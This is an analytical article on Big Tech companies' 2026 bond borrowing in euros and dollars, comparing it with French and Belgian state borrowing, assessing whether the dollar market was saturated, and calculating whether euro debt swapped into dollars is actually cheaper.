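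### Have US companies overtaken French ones?

Reuters' version of the claim is more plausible, but whether it has come true depends on which bonds one counts. Reuters did not say whether Morgan Stanley meant the bonds companies sell in a year or all their outstanding bonds, or whether it included banks.

The US comes out strongest when only new bonds from non-financial companies are counted. ING's *Euro Credit Supply* (2026), which uses Dealogic data, puts the total for the first half of 2026 at €289bn. US companies sold €67.7bn of that, or 23%, up from about €50bn in the first half of 2025.

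ING shows the totals for individual countries only on a chart, without exact figures. Still, the other numbers make a French lead unlikely. Companies from all countries except the US sold about €222bn:

€289.4bn − €67.7bn = €221.7bn

French companies would have needed more than 30% of this to beat the US, leaving less than 70% for Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and everyone else. So the US was probably already ahead on this measure by the middle of the year.

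The result is much less clear when banks are included. US banks and other financial firms sold another €22.4bn, which takes the US total to €90.1bn. Borrowers from other countries, including financial firms, sold about €424bn, and French borrowers would have needed only 21% of that to match the US. France has several of the euro zone's largest banks, so it could well have reached that share. ING's totals also exclude covered bonds, which give investors a claim on a pool of mortgages or other loans. French banks sell many of these, so including them would probably improve France's position further.

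France also seems to be ahead on bonds outstanding. The fund data site Trackinsight lists the main countries in a large fund that tracks Bloomberg's index of euro corporate bonds, including bank bonds. At the end of September 2026, France was first on the list, followed by the US and Germany. The site does not state that the list is ordered by size, but such lists usually are.

A country's share of outstanding bonds changes slowly because one year's sales are small compared with the bonds already in the market. US companies' share of a similar index rose from 19.58% at the start of 2026 to 20.12% by the middle of the year, according to Morningstar. Duquerroy and colleagues calculated that the hyperscalers' roughly €40bn of euro bonds made up slightly over 1% of the benchmark indices in August. At that rate, the €15bn that Alphabet and Meta sold in November would add about 0.4 percentage points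 to the US share, which would be enough to overtake France only if the gap was already very small.

Big Tech alone is far behind France on all of these measures. It accounts for slightly over 1% of outstanding bonds, while all US companies together account for about 20% and still seem to be behind French companies. French non-financial companies would have needed only about 11% of non-US bond sales in the first half to match the hyperscalers' €23.5bn, and they almost certainly sold more than that.

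The Next Web could have made a better-supported claim about individual companies. By August, Amazon and Alphabet had sold more euro bonds in 2026 than any other non-financial company, according to Duquerroy and colleagues. But they had not been borrowing in euros for long. At the end of May, Alphabet was only the seventh-largest borrower in an index of outstanding non-financial euro bonds, Reuters reported.

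Reuters also called the €60bn from US companies a record. It must have meant a record for that point in the year, because ING's figures show that US companies sold €92.2bn in the whole of 2025 and €98.3bn in 2019. They have probably broken the annual record since. In early September, GlobalCapital's *Don’t fear the Reverse Yankees* put their euro bond sales for the year so far at €83.7bn. The two November sales bring this to at least €98.7bn, though GlobalCapital and ING may count differently.

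### Was the €50bn forecast right?

Morgan Stanley's €50bn forecast looks too high. Alphabet and Amazon had already sold €23.5bn when Reuters reported it, so the bank was expecting about €26.5bn more in the last seven months of the year. None came until November, when Alphabet and Meta sold €15bn within three days. That brought the total to €38.5bn, or 77% of the forecast.

To reach €50bn, the hyperscalers would have to sell another €11.5bn in December, normally a very quiet month. All non-financial companies together sold €8.3bn of euro bonds in December 2025, by ING's count, and less than €5bn in each of the three Decembers before that. A single sale could still raise enough, but it would have to be bigger than Meta's.

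Morgan Stanley did not expect euro bonds to pay for most of the AI boom. It forecast nearly $570bn of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, and borrowers had raised about $236bn of that by the end of May, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). At early June's exchange rate, €50bn was about $58bn, or a tenth of the full-year forecast.

### How much does the French state borrow?

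The French state's borrowing is on a different scale. Agence France Trésor, the government agency that manages the state's debt, set the 2026 programme at €310bn in its *Indicative State financing programme for 2026* (2025). The target was unchanged at the end of September, when the agency had completed 85% of it, or about €264bn, according to Agence France Trésor's *The State budget*. Journal du Net's *La France va emprunter un montant record de 340 milliards d'euros* (2026) reported that the plan for 2027 is a record €340bn.

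Both programmes are net of buybacks, so the agency subtracts bonds it buys back early but not those it repays on schedule. The figures are therefore closer to gross issuance than to net issuance, and it is fair to compare them with the total value of the bonds the tech companies sold. In 2025 the state sold €347.7bn of bonds and bought back €47.7bn, which made €300bn on this measure.

The table compares the hyperscalers' euro bonds with the French programmes and with two other public borrowers.

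| Borrower | Amount | Hyperscalers' actual €38.5bn, as a share | Forecast €50bn, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French state, 2026 programme | €310bn | 12% | 16% |
| French state, 2027 programme | €340bn | 11% | 15% |
| French state, 2026, after scheduled repayments | about €140bn | 27% | 36% |
| European Union, first quarter of 2026 | about €71bn | 54% | 70% |
| Belgian state, 2026 gross requirement | €59.6bn | 65% | 84% |

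The French figure after repayments is the most favourable to The Next Web's claim. More than half of what the state borrows goes to replace old bonds. It has to refinance €189.2bn in 2027, which is €19.4bn more than in 2026, according to Journal du Net, so the 2026 figure is about €169.8bn:

€310bn − €169.8bn ≈ €140bn

The hyperscalers have had few euro bonds to repay so far, so nearly all of their €38.5bn is additional money from investors. Net of repayments, they borrowed a little more than a quarter as much as the French state, which is a lot for three companies.

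The French amounts exclude short-term bills, which the state sells every week and repays within a year. France had €221bn of these bills outstanding at the end of June, according to Agence France Trésor's *Monthly Bulletin* (2026).

The difference in outstanding debt is larger still, because France has been borrowing on this scale for years. The state had €2,882bn of bonds and bills outstanding at the end of July, according to Agence France Trésor's August bulletin. The hyperscalers' euro bonds were equal to about 1.4% of that in August and about 1.9% after the November sales.

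The European Union's figure covers only the first quarter of 2026. It is the difference between two totals, with and without the European Commission's borrowing, in the *Government Bond Data Report Q1 2026* (2026) from AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms. The governments of the EU countries and the UK sold €1,149bn of bonds and bills in that quarter. Amazon's €14.5bn sale, the hyperscalers' only one in euros in those months, equalled 1.3% of this.

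Belgium is a closer match for Big Tech. The news service MNI puts the Belgian state's 2026 borrowing requirement at €59.6bn gross, or €26.4bn excluding repayments of older debt. The hyperscalers' €38.5bn is well above the second figure, so they probably raised more new money in euros than the Belgian government needed.

### What the totals leave out

Long bonds put more pressure on the bond market than the same amount of short ones, because their prices fall further when yields rise. Investors who buy €1bn of a 30-year bond with a 3.5% coupon take on about as much interest-rate risk as they would with €3.7bn of a five-year one.

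Long bonds make up a larger share of the tech companies' bond sales than of the French state's. Alphabet in May and Meta in November sold a combined €18bn, of which €2.75bn, or 15%, was due in more than 30 years. In the first half of 2026, the French state sold €211.5bn, of which €12.2bn, or 6%, was in its 30- to 50-year category. The companies' €18bn equalled about 5% of everything the state sold in 2025, while their €2.75bn equalled about 10% of the 30- to 50-year bonds it sold that year.

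Hyperscalers also borrow for longer than most other companies. About 47% of Alphabet's May sale was in notes due in 2039 or later. By ING's count, bonds of 12 years or longer made up about 24% of euro bond sales by all non-financial companies in the first half.

Annual totals also don't show how suddenly the tech companies borrow. The French state spreads its sales over the year and publishes its auction calendar in advance, so investors can set money aside. In March, Amazon sold more than half as much in a single sale as the state sold all month, and investors had about a day's notice.

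Demand for long French bonds was strong at the start of the year. In February, a month before Amazon's sale, investors ordered more than €135bn of a new 30-year bond, according to Agence France Trésor's *Launch of the new OAT 4.40% 25 May 2057* (2026), and the state sold €8bn. Orders were about 17 times the amount sold, which does not suggest a shortage of buyers, even allowing for some inflated orders.

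The state has since relied less on very long bonds, with the 30- to 50-year category falling from 8% of its sales in 2025 to 6% in the first half of 2026. The agency adjusts its sales to what investors want, so weaker demand for long bonds may be one reason. But the share could recover in the second half, and the sales figures alone cannot show whether the tech companies contributed to the fall.

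## Did the dollar market run out of room?

The dollar market did not run out of room. The five hyperscalers sold about $207bn of dollar bonds between January and early November 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. But many investors already owned a lot of these companies' debt, and from the spring they wanted higher yields to buy more. That may have encouraged the later euro sales, but it doesn't explain the first, which Alphabet made about a year before the clear signs of strain.

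In July The Next Web claimed that American tech had turned to Europe because it had "run short of dollars to borrow". A week later *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) also linked the foreign bonds to a saturated dollar market.

### How one borrower can fill up a market

A bond market is saturated with a borrower when the usual buyers of its bonds hold about as much as they want, or as much as their rules allow. Other companies may still borrow easily.

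Many funds can put only a small share of their money into any one company, to limit the damage if it defaults. Suppose a $10bn fund has a limit of 2%, or $200m, and already owns $170m of Amazon bonds. It can buy only $30m more, however attractive the yield. If many funds are in this position, Amazon has to find new investors or persuade those with room left to take more. Investors also have limited money to spend, as Debbie Carlson points out in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

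A fund with no spare cash can still buy a new bond by selling an older one. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson compared this to selling one house to buy another, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (智通财经, 2026). The difference, he said, is that these bonds are already plentiful and most portfolios are fairly full of them. When many funds sell at once, yields on the older bonds rise. Investors won't buy a new Amazon bond at 5.5% if a similar older one yields 5.6%, so Amazon has to pay more even if its finances haven't changed. It usually has to offer a larger new-issue concession as well.

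Investors who expect more sales also have a reason to wait. Travis King of Voya Investment Management said that everyone knew many more bonds were coming and wanted to leave room for the next deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by 许 in *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, made a similar point to Carlson. He doubted that a company expecting its AI investments to return 30% to 50% would mind paying another 0.5 or 1 percentage point on its bonds, so a better deal might follow even a good one. Spreads widen when investors hold back, so waiting can itself produce the better deal they expect.

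Not all fund managers can stay away, however, because clients judge many of them against a bond index, and each new sale increases the company's weight in that index. A manager can fall behind the index by holding too little of the debt if the bonds recover, or too much if the companies keep issuing more. Ryan Jungk of Newfleet Asset Management said that misjudging tech debt would largely determine a manager's results for the year.

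### The dollar sales

The table shows the hyperscalers' large dollar sales since October 2025 for which orders, spreads or coupons are available. The cover ratios use peak orders. Alphabet also sold $20bn of dollar bonds in February 2026, and Oracle had sold $25bn earlier in the year.

| Date | Company | Amount | Peak orders | Cover ratio | Spread over US Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta | $30bn | $125bn | 4.2 | 110 basis points (40 years) |
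| March 2026 | Amazon | $37bn | $126bn | 3.4 | 130 (50 years) |
| April 2026 | Meta | $25bn | $96bn | 3.8 | 147 (40 years) |
| July 2026 | Amazon | $25bn | $62bn | 2.5 | 125 (40 years) |
| August 2026 | Alphabet | $25bn | $115bn | 4.6 | 130 (40 years) |
| 29 October 2026 | Microsoft | $25bn | n/a | n/a | 95 (30 years) |
| 2 November 2026 | Oracle | $10bn | n/a | n/a | n/a (coupons 7%–8.65%) |
| 3 November 2026 | Meta | $15bn | $58bn | 3.9 | 220 (30 years) |

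Meta's bond sale in October 2025 drew $125bn of orders, the most that any company had received for a bond sale. The previous record was $120bn, for the US pharmacy company CVS Health in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). Amazon drew about as many orders as Meta in March 2026 and sold $37bn of dollar bonds, more than the $25bn to $30bn its banks had first suggested, according to Treasury & Risk. But *Amazon’s mega bond sale is cheap* (2026), a column in The Star, argued that Amazon had to offer generous terms because it was selling so much.

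By the end of April, investors were showing some fatigue. Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reported that nearly all six tranches of Meta's $25bn sale had higher risk premiums than its October bonds. The spread on the longest tranche was 147 basis points, up from 110 on a similar bond in October, according to The Technology Express' *Meta Raises $25B Bonds as AI Debt Demand Weakens*. Orders fell by almost a quarter, mostly because Meta was selling fewer bonds. The ratio of orders to bonds on offer slipped only from 4.2 to 3.8.

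The clearest sign of saturation was weaker demand for the $25bn bond sale that Amazon announced on 7 July. Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25bn of bonds in June, and SpaceX's had soon fallen in price. Bank of America called Amazon's sale a surprise. Peak orders were about half those for Amazon's March sale, and the cover ratio of 2.5 was well below the 2026 average of about four for US investment-grade sales, according to TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026).

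Some reports give a cover ratio of 1.6 for the same sale. That figure uses final orders, which fell to about $41bn after the banks cut the spread (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, calculated that the hyperscalers' cover ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. His July figure is probably based on final orders too, so it isn't comparable with the peak ratios in the table.

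Amazon paid 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds, and the spreads on hyperscalers' existing bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, according to Bank of America figures cited in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield* (Gerut, 2026). Some spreads widened more, including the spread on Amazon's 5.65% notes due in 2046, which rose by about 21 basis points. That alone would lower the notes' price by roughly 2.5% of principal.

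But Amazon still borrowed at fairly low spreads. It paid 55 basis points over Treasuries for five years, 80 for ten and 125 for forty, according to Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026). In March it had paid 130 for fifty years. The 30- and 40-year tranches totalled $6.25bn, and an extra 20 basis points on that adds $12.5m a year in interest. Amazon's capital budget for 2026 was about $200bn at the time, so the extra cost was unlikely to deter it. Bank of America did not consider the pushback very significant yet.

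**Alphabet, August.** At the end of July, the rating agency S&P warned of fatigue in the market (Fortune, 2026). A week later, Alphabet offered $25bn of bonds and received about $115bn of orders (Dina, 2026). The cover ratio of 4.6 was the highest in the table, a month after the lowest. Whatever limits investors had reached in July, they still had plenty of money for Alphabet at the right price.

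That price was higher than before. While the order book was open, Alphabet was offering spreads up to 40 basis points wider than on its existing bonds, according to 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). The final concession was probably smaller, because the banks cut the spread on the longest tranche from 155 basis points to 130, according to 新浪财经's *谷歌母公司Alphabet发行250亿美元投资级债券* (2026). Alphabet also told investors that it planned to sell bonds in the US twice a year, probably to reassure them that it would not sell more within weeks.

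Microsoft's $25bn bond sale on 29 October was its first in the US investment-grade market for more than nine years (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). It paid 45 basis points over Treasuries on five-year bonds, 65 on ten-year bonds and 95 on thirty-year bonds. In 2017 it paid 85 basis points on ten-year bonds (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*), so its ten-year spread was lower during the AI borrowing boom than before it.

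Microsoft did have to pay a wider spread on its new 30-year notes than its existing bonds were trading at. Its older notes due in 2057 were at 74 basis points over Treasuries, 21 less than the new notes, and the older notes' spread had already widened by about 15 basis points during October. The comparison is approximate because the older notes have a much lower coupon.

**Oracle and Meta, November.** Oracle paid far more. Its $10bn sale on 2 November had five tranches, which EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) lists:

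- $2bn due in 2029, at 7%
- $1.75bn due in 2031, at 7.45%
- $2.25bn due in 2033, at 7.85%
- $2.5bn due in 2037, at 8%
- $1.5bn due in 2046, at 8.65%

The average coupon is about 7.8%, or $777m of interest a year. Oracle has a much weaker credit rating than the other four companies. It had promised to raise no more than $20bn of new money from investors through its 2030 financial year, half of it from shares, so its bondholders have less reason to worry about new supply.

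Meta sold $15bn the next day. Peak orders were 3.9 times the amount on offer, about average for the big tech companies' sales in 2026, according to 观点网's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). But Meta paid 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries on its 30-year bond, nearly 0.9 more than in April. The April bond in this comparison was probably a 30-year one sold at about 1.3 points, since the 40-year spread was 1.47. The increase costs Meta about $9m a year for every $1bn it borrows. Meta had to offer a much higher spread than in April to get roughly the same cover ratio on a smaller sale.

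Investors charged the three companies different rates on five-year bonds within one week. Microsoft paid 5.2%, Meta paid 5.85%, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026), and Oracle paid 7.45%. Microsoft's spread of 45 basis points implies a five-year Treasury yield of 4.75%. If that yield did not change over the next few days, Meta's spread was about 110 basis points and Oracle's about 270.

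### Were investors short of money?

Most other companies did not struggle to borrow, as they should have if investors had run short of dollars. In the week of Amazon's July sale, spreads on ten-year bonds widened by 12 basis points for Alphabet and 16 for Meta, but the average for investment-grade companies rose by only 2. Slok found that the cover ratio for all investment-grade bonds had fallen by about half a point since February, much less than the hyperscalers' ratio had. In September, Queen said that spreads for most other investment-grade companies were still historically narrow.

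So investors had money but were reluctant to put much more of it into the same few companies. The Next Web's July article, which also makes the claim about a shortage of dollars, supports this point by describing buyers as "running out of space, not confidence".

By autumn, investors' confidence in the hyperscalers had become a problem too. Slok pointed to the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. These had risen for the hyperscalers but not for banks, which he took as a sign that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' ability to repay. Investors can trade these swaps without having room for another bond, so full portfolios are a less obvious explanation for the rise.

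The dollar sales also suggest that volume was only part of the problem. Amazon paid a spread of 125 basis points on its 40-year bond in July, against 147 for Meta in April, even though Amazon sold $62bn of dollar bonds in the first seven months of 2026 and Meta sold $25bn. Meta's jump in November came after its free cash flow had turned negative, so some of the extra 0.9 points was probably for credit risk.

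If US funds have reached their limits on how much of a company's debt they can hold, the company can issue bonds in euros and sell them to European funds that own none of its debt. But moving to euros won't help much if investors doubt that the company's AI spending will pay off, because European investors may have the same doubts.

### How much of the borrowing stayed in dollars?

Atkins puts the five companies' dollar bond sales at $182bn for 2026 through October, compared with $93.3bn in 2025 and less than $17bn in 2024. The individual sales add up to the same total: $62bn for Amazon, $45bn for Alphabet, and $25bn each for Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Oracle's and Meta's November sales bring the total to $207bn.

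智通财经's *AI融资狂潮降温？* (2026) also gives $182bn, but as the total by early July. That total includes $50bn sold by Nvidia and SpaceX and leaves out Microsoft, which had not yet sold anything. The five hyperscalers had sold $132bn by then.

Amounts in other currencies are harder to establish. Amazon had issued $92bn of debt in 2026 by early July, according to Bank of America. Subtracting its dollar bonds leaves about $30bn in other currencies. The table's figure for Alphabet includes the $35.8bn it had raised in other currencies by September and November's €6bn bond sale, but excludes its later sales in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars.

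| Company | Dollar bonds, 2026 | Other currencies, 2026 | Non-dollar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $62bn | about $30bn | 33% |
| Alphabet | $45bn | about $43bn | 49% |
| Meta | $40bn | about $10bn | 20% |
| Oracle | $35bn | none known | 0% |
| Microsoft | $25bn | none known | 0% |
| Total | $207bn | about $83bn | 29% |

This is very close to Bank of America's estimate. In early June the bank put non-dollar bonds at 30% of the hyperscalers' bond funding for the year, double the earlier share, Reuters reported. The estimate is also consistent with 2025, when the companies sold about $108bn of bonds worldwide, of which roughly $15bn, or 14%, was not in dollars.

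The hyperscalers seem to have issued no non-dollar bonds in 2024, as The Next Web points out, but they hardly borrowed in dollars that year either, so the comparison makes the shift look bigger. Between 2025 and early November 2026, their annual borrowing rose by about $114bn in dollars and $68bn in other currencies, which means the dollar market supplied more than 60% of the increase.

Borrowing in other currencies still took a lot of pressure off the dollar market. To raise the same $83bn in dollars, the companies would have needed more than three additional sales the size of Amazon's in July. They could probably have found buyers, but at wider spreads.

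### What do the bankers say?

Bankers who arranged the foreign sales describe them as preparation for future borrowing. The companies expect to finance trillions of dollars of investment over the next few years, and it takes time to build a group of investors in a new market. Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas told Reuters in June that within 12 months some of the companies would be among the world's biggest bond issuers in any currency. John Servidea of JPMorgan said that selling bonds abroad also let the companies wait longer between US sales. Baratta and Servidea also mentioned benefits such as lower interest costs in some markets and having money in the currency the company will spend.

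Companies have good reason to wait longer between bond sales, because heavy borrowing pushes down the price of their existing bonds and investors need time to make room for more. Brij Khurana of Wellington Management said that investors were unwilling to hold large positions in a single company because it might borrow again in a few months. Investors have less reason to hold back if a company is known to sell bonds only once or twice a year.

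But the gaps between US sales have not been especially long. Amazon waited only four months between March and July, even though it sold Swiss franc and Canadian dollar bonds in the meantime. Alphabet waited six months, and so did Meta, which at that time borrowed only in dollars. The foreign sales let Amazon and Alphabet raise more between their US sales. Amazon told investors in July that it had met its dollar needs for 2026, and it had sold no more dollar bonds by the end of October.

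JPMorgan and BNP Paribas earn fees from these sales, so their bankers are unlikely to tell a reporter that a client went to Europe because American investors didn't want more of its bonds. Bankers can also be too optimistic. On 29 June, eight days before Amazon's cool reception, Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss reported no signs of saturation so far. Scott Schulte of Barclays pointed out that AI companies' debt was still a small part of the bonds outstanding, even though it was approaching 15% of new US investment-grade sales.

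Diversification and saturation partly overlap as explanations, because one aim of the foreign sales was to avoid flooding the dollar market, and a company can worry about that long before it happens. The dates of the sales can still show whether a company sold bonds abroad before or after American investors began to push back.

### Which explanation fits which sale?

| Euro sale | The dollar market at the time | Better explanation |
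|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, April 2025 | No sign of saturation with hyperscaler debt | Diversification |
| Alphabet, November 2025 | Meta had just received record orders | Mostly diversification |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $126bn of orders for the dollar part | Diversification, and the size of the sale |
| Alphabet, May 2026 | Meta had paid wider spreads in April | Both |
| Alphabet, November 2026 | Spreads rising, and two US sales already made | Both |
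| Meta, November 2026 | Spread nearly 0.9 points wider than in April | Mostly strain in the dollar market |

Alphabet's first euro sale, in April 2025, is the easiest to judge, because a dollar market saturated with its debt cannot explain it. The hyperscalers had only just begun to borrow heavily, and Meta's record dollar order book was still six months away.

Alphabet's second euro sale came within weeks of Meta's record. Bank of America later ranked Meta's October bonds among the weaker hyperscaler sales despite the huge order book, so the dollar market may have been under some early strain. But Alphabet was returning to investors who had bought its bonds in April, as a company would if it wanted to borrow regularly in euros.

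Amazon could have sold more in dollars in March. It had far more orders than bonds and had already enlarged the dollar part. But it wanted to raise more than $50bn in one week, and raising it all from the same investors would probably have required a larger concession. Amazon planned the euro part from the start, not in response to the dollar sale.

Alphabet's May sale was the first that saturation of the dollar market could have influenced, because it followed Meta's more expensive sale in April. But it also continued a pattern more than a year old. By November, saturation and diversification were almost impossible to separate as explanations. Alphabet had told investors it would sell bonds in the US market twice a year, and it had already done so in February and August. To raise more money from bonds before the new year, it had to go elsewhere or break that plan. The plan left room for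 diversification, but Alphabet had probably announced it because investors were worried about oversupply.

Meta is the best example for the saturation argument. It had sold $55bn of bonds in the US within about six months, in October 2025 and April 2026, and none abroad. *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the company opened its first euro sale the day after pricing the dollar bonds. Meta planned to raise about $20bn across both currencies, which would have left around $5bn for the euro bonds. It sold €9bn of them, about twice as much. Strong European demand was probably one reason, and the high cost of borrowing more in dollars may have been another. Even so, Meta raised more in dollars that week than in euros.

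Which companies borrowed abroad is also evidence against a shortage of dollars. If American investors had been turning borrowers away, the companies with the weakest demand at home should have gone abroad first. Instead, Alphabet has raised the largest share of its money in other currencies, even though it had the highest cover ratio of any dollar sale in the table. Oracle, which pays the highest interest rates of the five, has stayed in dollars, but this is weak evidence on its own because foreign investors might not be any more welcoming to a company with its rating.

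## Is borrowing in euros cheaper?

Euro bonds carry lower interest rates than dollar bonds, but a company that swaps the euros into dollars loses most of the saving and can end up paying more. A company that keeps the euros pays the lower rate but takes on currency risk, unless it earns or owns enough in euros to offset the debt.

Meta sold dollar bonds and euro bonds a day apart in November 2026, so the two sales make a good comparison. It pays 5.85% on the five-year dollar bonds and 4.3% on the euro notes due in 2031, a difference of $15.5m a year for every $1bn borrowed. Winnie Cisar of the research firm CreditSights told Marketplace that companies' borrowing rates in Europe were in some cases more than 1.5 percentage points lower than in the US.

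Nearly all of the gap between Meta's dollar and euro yields comes from the difference in general interest rates between the two currencies. The five-year US Treasury yield was about 4.75% that week, and the mid-swap rate for the euro notes was about 3.3%. Meta paid almost the same spread over each, about 110 basis points in dollars and 103 in euros.

### Why a lower coupon can cost as much

A company that borrows euros and spends dollars has to buy euros later to repay its lenders. If the euro has risen by then, the repayment costs more dollars. The company can remove this risk with a forward contract, an agreement to exchange currencies on a future date at a rate fixed today. But the forward rate already reflects the difference in interest rates, a relationship that economists call covered interest parity:

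F/S = (1 + dollar rate)/(1 + euro rate)

S is today's exchange rate, or spot rate, and F is the forward rate for one year from now, both in dollars per euro. Suppose the spot rate is $1.12, as it was in early November 2026, and one-year interest rates are 4.75% in dollars and 3.25% in euros:

F = 1.12 × 1.0475/1.0325 ≈ 1.1363

A company that borrows €100m for a year at 3.25% will owe €103.25m. It changes the €100m into $112m today and agrees to buy €103.25m in a year at the forward rate, for $117.32m. That is 4.75% more than the $112m it received, so it pays the dollar interest rate.

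Banks keep the forward rate close to this level. If it were still $1.12, a bank could borrow €100m, lend the $112m at 4.75% and receive $117.32m a year later. Buying the €103.25m it owed would cost only $115.64m, leaving a riskless profit of about $1.7m. Banks would make this trade, and their demand for forward euros would push the forward rate up until the profit was gone.

Parity held closely until the 2008 financial crisis but has been less exact since, and the cross-currency basis measures the gap that remains. *Credit Migration and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Liao, 2020), a study of corporate bonds in seven currencies, finds that these gaps persist for years even in calm markets. It also summarises work by Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), who trace the gaps to the cost of bank regulation. Trades like the one above take up space on a bank's balance sheet, and regulation makes that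 space expensive. Consistent with this, they found that short-term gaps jump at the end of each quarter, when banks want their balance sheets to look smaller.

### The swap, payment by payment

A forward contract fixes the exchange rate for a single payment. For a bond with years of coupons, companies normally use a cross-currency swap, which covers them all. Suppose a company sells €1bn of five-year bonds on Meta's terms, with a 4.3% coupon, and swaps the money into dollars at $1.12 to the euro.

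| When | Payments between the company and its bondholders | Payments between the company and the swap bank |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Company receives €1bn | Company pays €1bn and receives $1.12bn |
| Every year | Company pays €43m | Company receives €43m and pays interest on $1.12bn |
| At maturity | Company repays €1bn | Company receives €1bn and pays $1.12bn |

The euro payments cancel out, and the company in effect has a $1.12bn loan. Exchange rate changes don't affect what it owes, because both sides agreed at the start to swap back at $1.12 per euro. The cost of the loan depends on the dollar interest the bank charges.

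In a standard swap between the two currencies, one side pays a floating dollar rate and the other pays a floating euro rate plus the basis, b. The company has handed over euros, so it receives the euro rate plus b. But it owes its bondholders the euro rate plus its own spread, s(€), once a separate interest-rate swap has turned the fixed coupon into a floating one. It is therefore short by s(€) − b each year. The bank makes up the shortfall in euros, and the company pays for it with about the same amount of extra interest in dollars:

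swapped dollar cost ≈ dollar swap rate + s(€) − b

A negative basis makes the swap more expensive. If the euro spread is 100 basis points and b is −10, the company pays 110 over the dollar swap rate. If b is +10, it pays 90. Let s($) stand for the spread over dollar swaps that the company would pay on its own dollar bonds. The euro bond is then cheaper only if

s(€) − b < s($)

The difference between euro and dollar interest rates doesn't appear in this test at all.

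### Meta's bonds after a swap

Meta's November sales passed the test for five-year money but failed it for 30-year money, under the assumptions in the table below. Bankers usually quote dollar spreads over Treasuries, but the test needs spreads over dollar swap rates, which have been lower than Treasury yields in recent years. The table assumes that swap rates are lower by 20 basis points at five years and 80 at thirty, roughly as in 2025, and that the basis is −5. ING's *Is the increase in Reverse Yankee issuance a tailwind for EUR/USD?* (2025) forecast that the basis would stay between 0 and 5 basis points. Meta sold no 30-year euro notes, so the 30-year euro spread is estimated from its 2044 and 2065 notes.

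| Basis points | Five years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar spread over Treasuries | 110 | 220 |
| Assumed gap between Treasuries and dollar swaps | 20 | 80 |
| Dollar spread over swaps, s($) | 130 | 300 |
| Euro spread over mid-swaps, s(€) | 103 | 303 |
| Assumed basis, b | −5 | −5 |
| Swapped euro spread, s(€) − b | 108 | 308 |

By this formula, Meta would save 22 basis points on five-year debt by borrowing in euros and swapping into dollars, but lose 8 on 30-year debt. The formula is less accurate for long bonds because it treats a basis point in euros as equal to one in dollars. Euro interest rates are lower, so a payment far in the future is worth more today in euros than in dollars. The bank therefore charges more than one dollar basis point for each euro basis point, about 1.04 on five-year debt and 1.15 on 30-year debt at these rates. That cuts the five-year saving to about 18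 basis points and raises the 30-year loss to about 55.

A saving of 18 basis points on Meta's €1.75bn of 2031 notes is worth about €3m a year, whereas comparing the coupons would put it at €27m.

The long bonds show more clearly why comparing coupons can mislead. Meta's 30-year dollar bond yielded 7.36%, according to 昭东, 李迅典 and 陈欣's *美元市场融资成本上升，金融风险成为关注焦点，美科技巨头密集涌向欧洲发债* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. A 30-year euro bond would have yielded about 6.3%, but it would have cost Meta about 7.9% after a swap into dollars.

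The five-year saving is fragile and would disappear if dollar swap rates were level with Treasury yields. Meta's 2031 euro notes also seem to run for slightly less than five years, which makes their spread look a little better than it should. The bank also charges for the risk that Meta defaults on the swap. The 30-year result is safer, because a smaller gap between swaps and Treasuries would make the euro bond look even more expensive.

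The basis can also change sign. Barton's *Swap Spreads Key To Swings In X-ccy Basis* describes a period when it turned positive at many maturities. European companies were selling dollar bonds and swapping the money into euros, the opposite of what a US company does when it swaps a reverse Yankee bond into dollars. A US company that swaps at such a time pays less than its euro spread.

### Companies that keep the euros

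A company that needs euros anyway doesn't have to swap. It can spend the money on European data centres and staff, and pay the interest from European sales. John Bai, a finance professor at Northeastern University, made this point to Marketplace, and Duquerroy and colleagues list it among the usual reasons for borrowing abroad.

A company with euro income and assets bears currency risk only on the euro debt that they don't match. Suppose it owes €10bn and has European assets worth €7bn, and the euro rises from $1.12 to $1.21. The debt costs $900m more to repay, but the assets are worth $630m more. The company loses the difference, $270m, on the unmatched €3bn.

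Without any matching income or assets, Meta's 2031 notes would cost as much as its dollar bonds if the euro rose by about 1.5% a year:

1.0585/1.043 ≈ 1.0149

That would take the exchange rate from $1.12 to about $1.21 after five years. Meta saves money by borrowing in euros only if the euro rises more slowly than this or falls. The euro fell from about $1.16 in early June 2026 to $1.12 in early November, which reduced the dollar value of the €9bn of bonds Alphabet issued in May by about $0.4bn. The fall also reduced the dollar value of Alphabet's revenue in euros, which offset part of that gain.

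Both companies have plenty of foreign income. Amazon's international segment had $39.8bn of sales in the first quarter of 2026, up 19%, or 11% at constant exchange rates. A stronger euro therefore already helps Amazon, and euro debt would offset some of that benefit. But these sales overstate how much euro debt Amazon can match with euro income. The segment includes the UK, Japan and other countries outside the euro area, and Amazon can pay bondholders only from the euros left after European suppliers and wages, which take up much of its euro income.

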